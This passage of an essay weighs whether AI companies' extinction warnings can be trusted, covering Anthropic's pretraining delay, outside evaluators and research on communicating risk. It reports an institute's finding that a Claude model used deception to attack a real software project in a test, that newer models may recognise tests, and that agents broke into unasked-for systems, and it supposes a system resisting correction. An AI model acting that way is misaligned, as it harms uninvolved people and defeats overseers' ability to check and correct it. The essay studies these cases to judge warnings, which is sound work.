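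The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modeled the delay and estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Every two or three weeks without pretraining therefore delays those capabilities by about one day. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. The forecasters themselves want AI research to pause as soon as possible, and their estimates are very uncertain.

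They rated another step in the same announcement more highly. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasting model predicts that AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

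The figure of two to three days measures how much the delay helps, but not how much Anthropic loses by it. A company could lose customers to a rival by training its model six weeks late and still do almost nothing to postpone the danger. The size of the loss, and how willing an insincere company would be to accept it, matter more for judging sincerity.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or posing. A sincere company has a 60% chance of delaying for six weeks, and a posing company has a 30% chance, because a short delay is good publicity. If Anthropic delays for six weeks, the listener's estimate of the chance that it is sincere should rise from 50% to 67%. A two-year halt would be far more convincing. If a sincere company had a 10% chance of halting for that long and a posing company had a 0.5% chance, the estimate should rise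 from 50% to 95%.

But if the company does not halt for two years, the listener's belief in its sincerity should fall only from 50% to about 47% on the same figures, because even a sincere company would rarely stop alone while its rivals carried on. A small sacrifice is therefore modest evidence that the company is sincere, and the listener should not treat its small size as good evidence of bad faith.

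Slowing down may not have been a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. If the first-day valuation is a guide, that added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. One morning is very little data, and the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. Still, if investors reward a company for slowing down, even an insincere company has a reason to do it.

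Outsiders also can't tell whether pretraining would really have started in November. Complex projects run late for many reasons, and a company could present an ordinary postponement as a principled one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic's delay would have been easier to believe if the company had told outside evaluators beforehand when pretraining was due to start and what standard the model had to meet, then let them report whether it waited. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would be a more lasting sacrifice, and evaluators could check it by counting staff.

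### Findings that do not rest on the maker's word

Even if Anthropic proved it was sincere, it could still be mistaken, and outside testing helps to check for that. Earlier tests by the British government's AI Security Institute had supported Anthropic's claims about hacking. In October 2026, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which bears more directly on alignment. The institute reported that a Claude model had used deception to attack a real software project during a test in July, and found that no harm had resulted.

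It then replayed the situation to find out why the model behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real and unconnected person did not make it less likely to attack. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the comforting explanation that the model took the situation for an exercise.

Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates can accept this finding without trusting Anthropic. The institute had no model to sell, and it had a reason to play the incident down because the attack happened in its own test. Its report went against its own interest, a little like the criminal's argument for stricter law enforcement.

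However, the finding does not show how often customers would see such conduct, because the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test. An attack on one software project is also far less serious than the death of everyone. Outsiders can examine only existing models, and Hubinger's estimate concerns future ones.

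Amodei's answer is outside evaluators, which he promised in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that the law require them at every frontier company. Karpf had objected that Amodei's comparison with banking regulators fails, because banks obey their regulators for fear of serious government penalties.

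That is a strong objection if the evaluators' job is to restrain the company. Helping the public judge a warning takes less power. An evaluator who can publish a disagreement with Anthropic is useful to listeners even without authority to punish the company. But the evaluator must be free to publish without permission, and the company must not be able to end the evaluator's access after an unwelcome report. Otherwise listeners would have to wonder what the evaluator had left out.

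### Uncertainty, interests and something to do

Speakers without test results can still word their warnings carefully. The research on how to do this comes from other subjects, and none of the studies below tested alignment warnings.

Speakers may fear that audiences will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without being told how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

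This suggests that a speaker would lose less trust by saying "somewhere between 5% and 40%" than by saying "nobody really knows". But a statistical office calculates its range from data by a known method, whereas a range for the risk of human extinction is another judgement by the person who made the original estimate. The range may make that estimate look more precise than it is.

Disclosing an interest is riskier. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with advice from someone who had seen the jar better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told some people that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

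| Adviser's payment | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

After the payment was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated by another $4.00. The listeners became more sceptical, but they discounted the advice by only another $2.67, so their estimates ended up $1.33 higher than if they had not known about the payment. Advisers may have felt that misleading a listener was acceptable once the listener had been warned, or they may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected.

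The advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect and their listeners could not consult anyone else, so the result may not apply to public warnings about AI. Disclosure would add little to an essay by Amodei, whose interest is well known, but it would matter more for a professor with shares in an AI company. The experiment suggests that someone other than the speaker should check the claim after a disclosure, because audiences tend to correct too little for an interest they know about.

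A frightening message also works better if it gives people something to do. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 for messages that assured people they could take the recommended action and that it would work, and 0.21 for messages without this assurance. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the larger effect moves the average person past about 67% of the comparison group, and the smaller one past about 58%.

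Much of that research concerns health, where a person can get vaccinated or stop smoking. People can't take a similar step to protect themselves from superintelligence. A speaker can ask them to support a law, but one person's support makes very little difference, and nobody knows how much the law would help. Promising otherwise would make the warning more persuasive but less honest. The two groups of messages also came largely from different studies, so the assurance may not explain all of the difference between them.

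### One warning, rewritten

"More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade" is short and memorable, but a listener can do little with it except believe or disbelieve the speaker. It doesn't even settle on a number, since 11% and 90% are both more than 10%. Here is how an invented employee of an AI company might put a similar warning:

> I think there is about a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. I don't expect today's models to do it, but I expect companies to use AI to build more capable AI faster than people can check the results. One of those systems could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and be capable enough to stop us from correcting it. We have seen small parts of this. In 2026 AI agents broke into a company's systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and a government institute saw another model attack a real software project during a test. Neither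 incident came close to killing anyone. The step from these incidents to extinction is my own judgement. I have no formula for the 15%, and informed people have given me figures from almost zero to 40%. By the end of 2028, I want outside testers to hide unwanted aims in some of our models and see whether our safety team can find them. If the team finds nine out of ten, I will lower my estimate to 10%. If it doesn't, I will raise it to 20%. I own shares in my company, which could rise if this warning makes our models sound powerful, and we can afford strict rules more easily than our smaller rivals can. I am asking you to support a law that makes every company, including mine, submit its most capable models to outside testing. You may think that law worthwhile even if my estimate is much too high.

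The part about 2028 helps a listener most. If no extinction had happened by then, that would settle very little, just as a quiet New Year's Eve settled little about Y2K. The speaker therefore has to name something that could happen sooner and would look different if the warning were wrong. Coxon came close in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. State of AI reports Coxon as saying that events could slip out of control before 2028 in the most aggressive scenarios. But if 2027 passes safely, Coxon can fairly reply that those scenarios were never the most likely.

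The three percentages must also be consistent. If the speaker thinks the safety team is equally likely to succeed or fail, the estimates of 10% after a success and 20% after a failure must average to today's 15%, and they do. Someone who would raise the estimate after a failure but keep it at 15% after a success should already be above 15%. A listener with no knowledge of AI can check this, and can check in 2029 whether the speaker changed the estimate as promised.

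The test in the example is still imperfect. A team might find aims that testers had planted but miss one that arose on its own in training. A capable model might also hide its aims better than any model available in 2028. The speaker would have to defend the choice of test, but critics would have something specific to dispute.

Rewriting the warning does not make the 15% better founded. It is still one person's guess about an event without precedent, and nobody has observed the later steps of the mechanism. The speaker also still owns the shares. A longer statement from an AI company will not persuade a listener who thinks these companies lie, and a dishonest speaker could make the same statement.

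Most people would also never read it. Retelling strips out most details, as the triclosan experiments showed, and a headline writer would probably keep the 15% and drop the rest. The speaker can prepare by writing a short version, such as "We can't reliably find hidden aims in AI models, so let outsiders test them before we build stronger ones." This version leaves out extinction and the number. It will attract less attention, but outsiders can investigate its claim now.

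### Whether this is only better persuasion

Someone who reads the warnings as hype could object that all this advice just teaches companies to market themselves more effectively. A company that learns to admit uncertainty, disclose its shares and invite a friendly evaluator may seem more trustworthy without deserving it. The objection is partly right. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured whether frightening messages changed people, not whether people should have changed, and a false alarm would presumably also be more effective if it included a helpful suggestion.

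The aim should be to help people judge warnings correctly, which includes rejecting weak ones. This is a different goal from making people more likely to believe warnings, and an experiment could distinguish the two. Researchers would show people both sound and unsound warnings, then measure how much more they believed the sound ones, instead of their average belief in all the warnings. The figures below are invented.

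| Version of the warnings | Belief in sound warnings | Belief in unsound warnings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| More frightening | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easier to check | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

The more frightening version persuades more people whether or not the warning is sound, and doesn't help them tell sound warnings from unfounded ones. The version that is easier to check persuades fewer people on average, but it doubles the gap between how many believe a sound warning and how many believe an unfounded one. Stating what would show a warning wrong ought to help people tell them apart, because a speaker with no evidence will find it hard to name a test without a real risk of failing it. Assuring the audience that they can do something might help them act on a sound warning, but there is no obvious reason it would help them recognise one.

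Nobody yet knows which warnings about superintelligence are sound, so researchers would have to use older warnings whose outcome is known. The forecast that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail in 2000 could serve as an unsound warning, and an early warning about the shared date fault in hospital software could serve as a sound one. The researchers would need to disguise the details so that participants couldn't rely on remembering what happened. They would also have to decide which warnings count as sound, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the facts, as they still do over Y2K.
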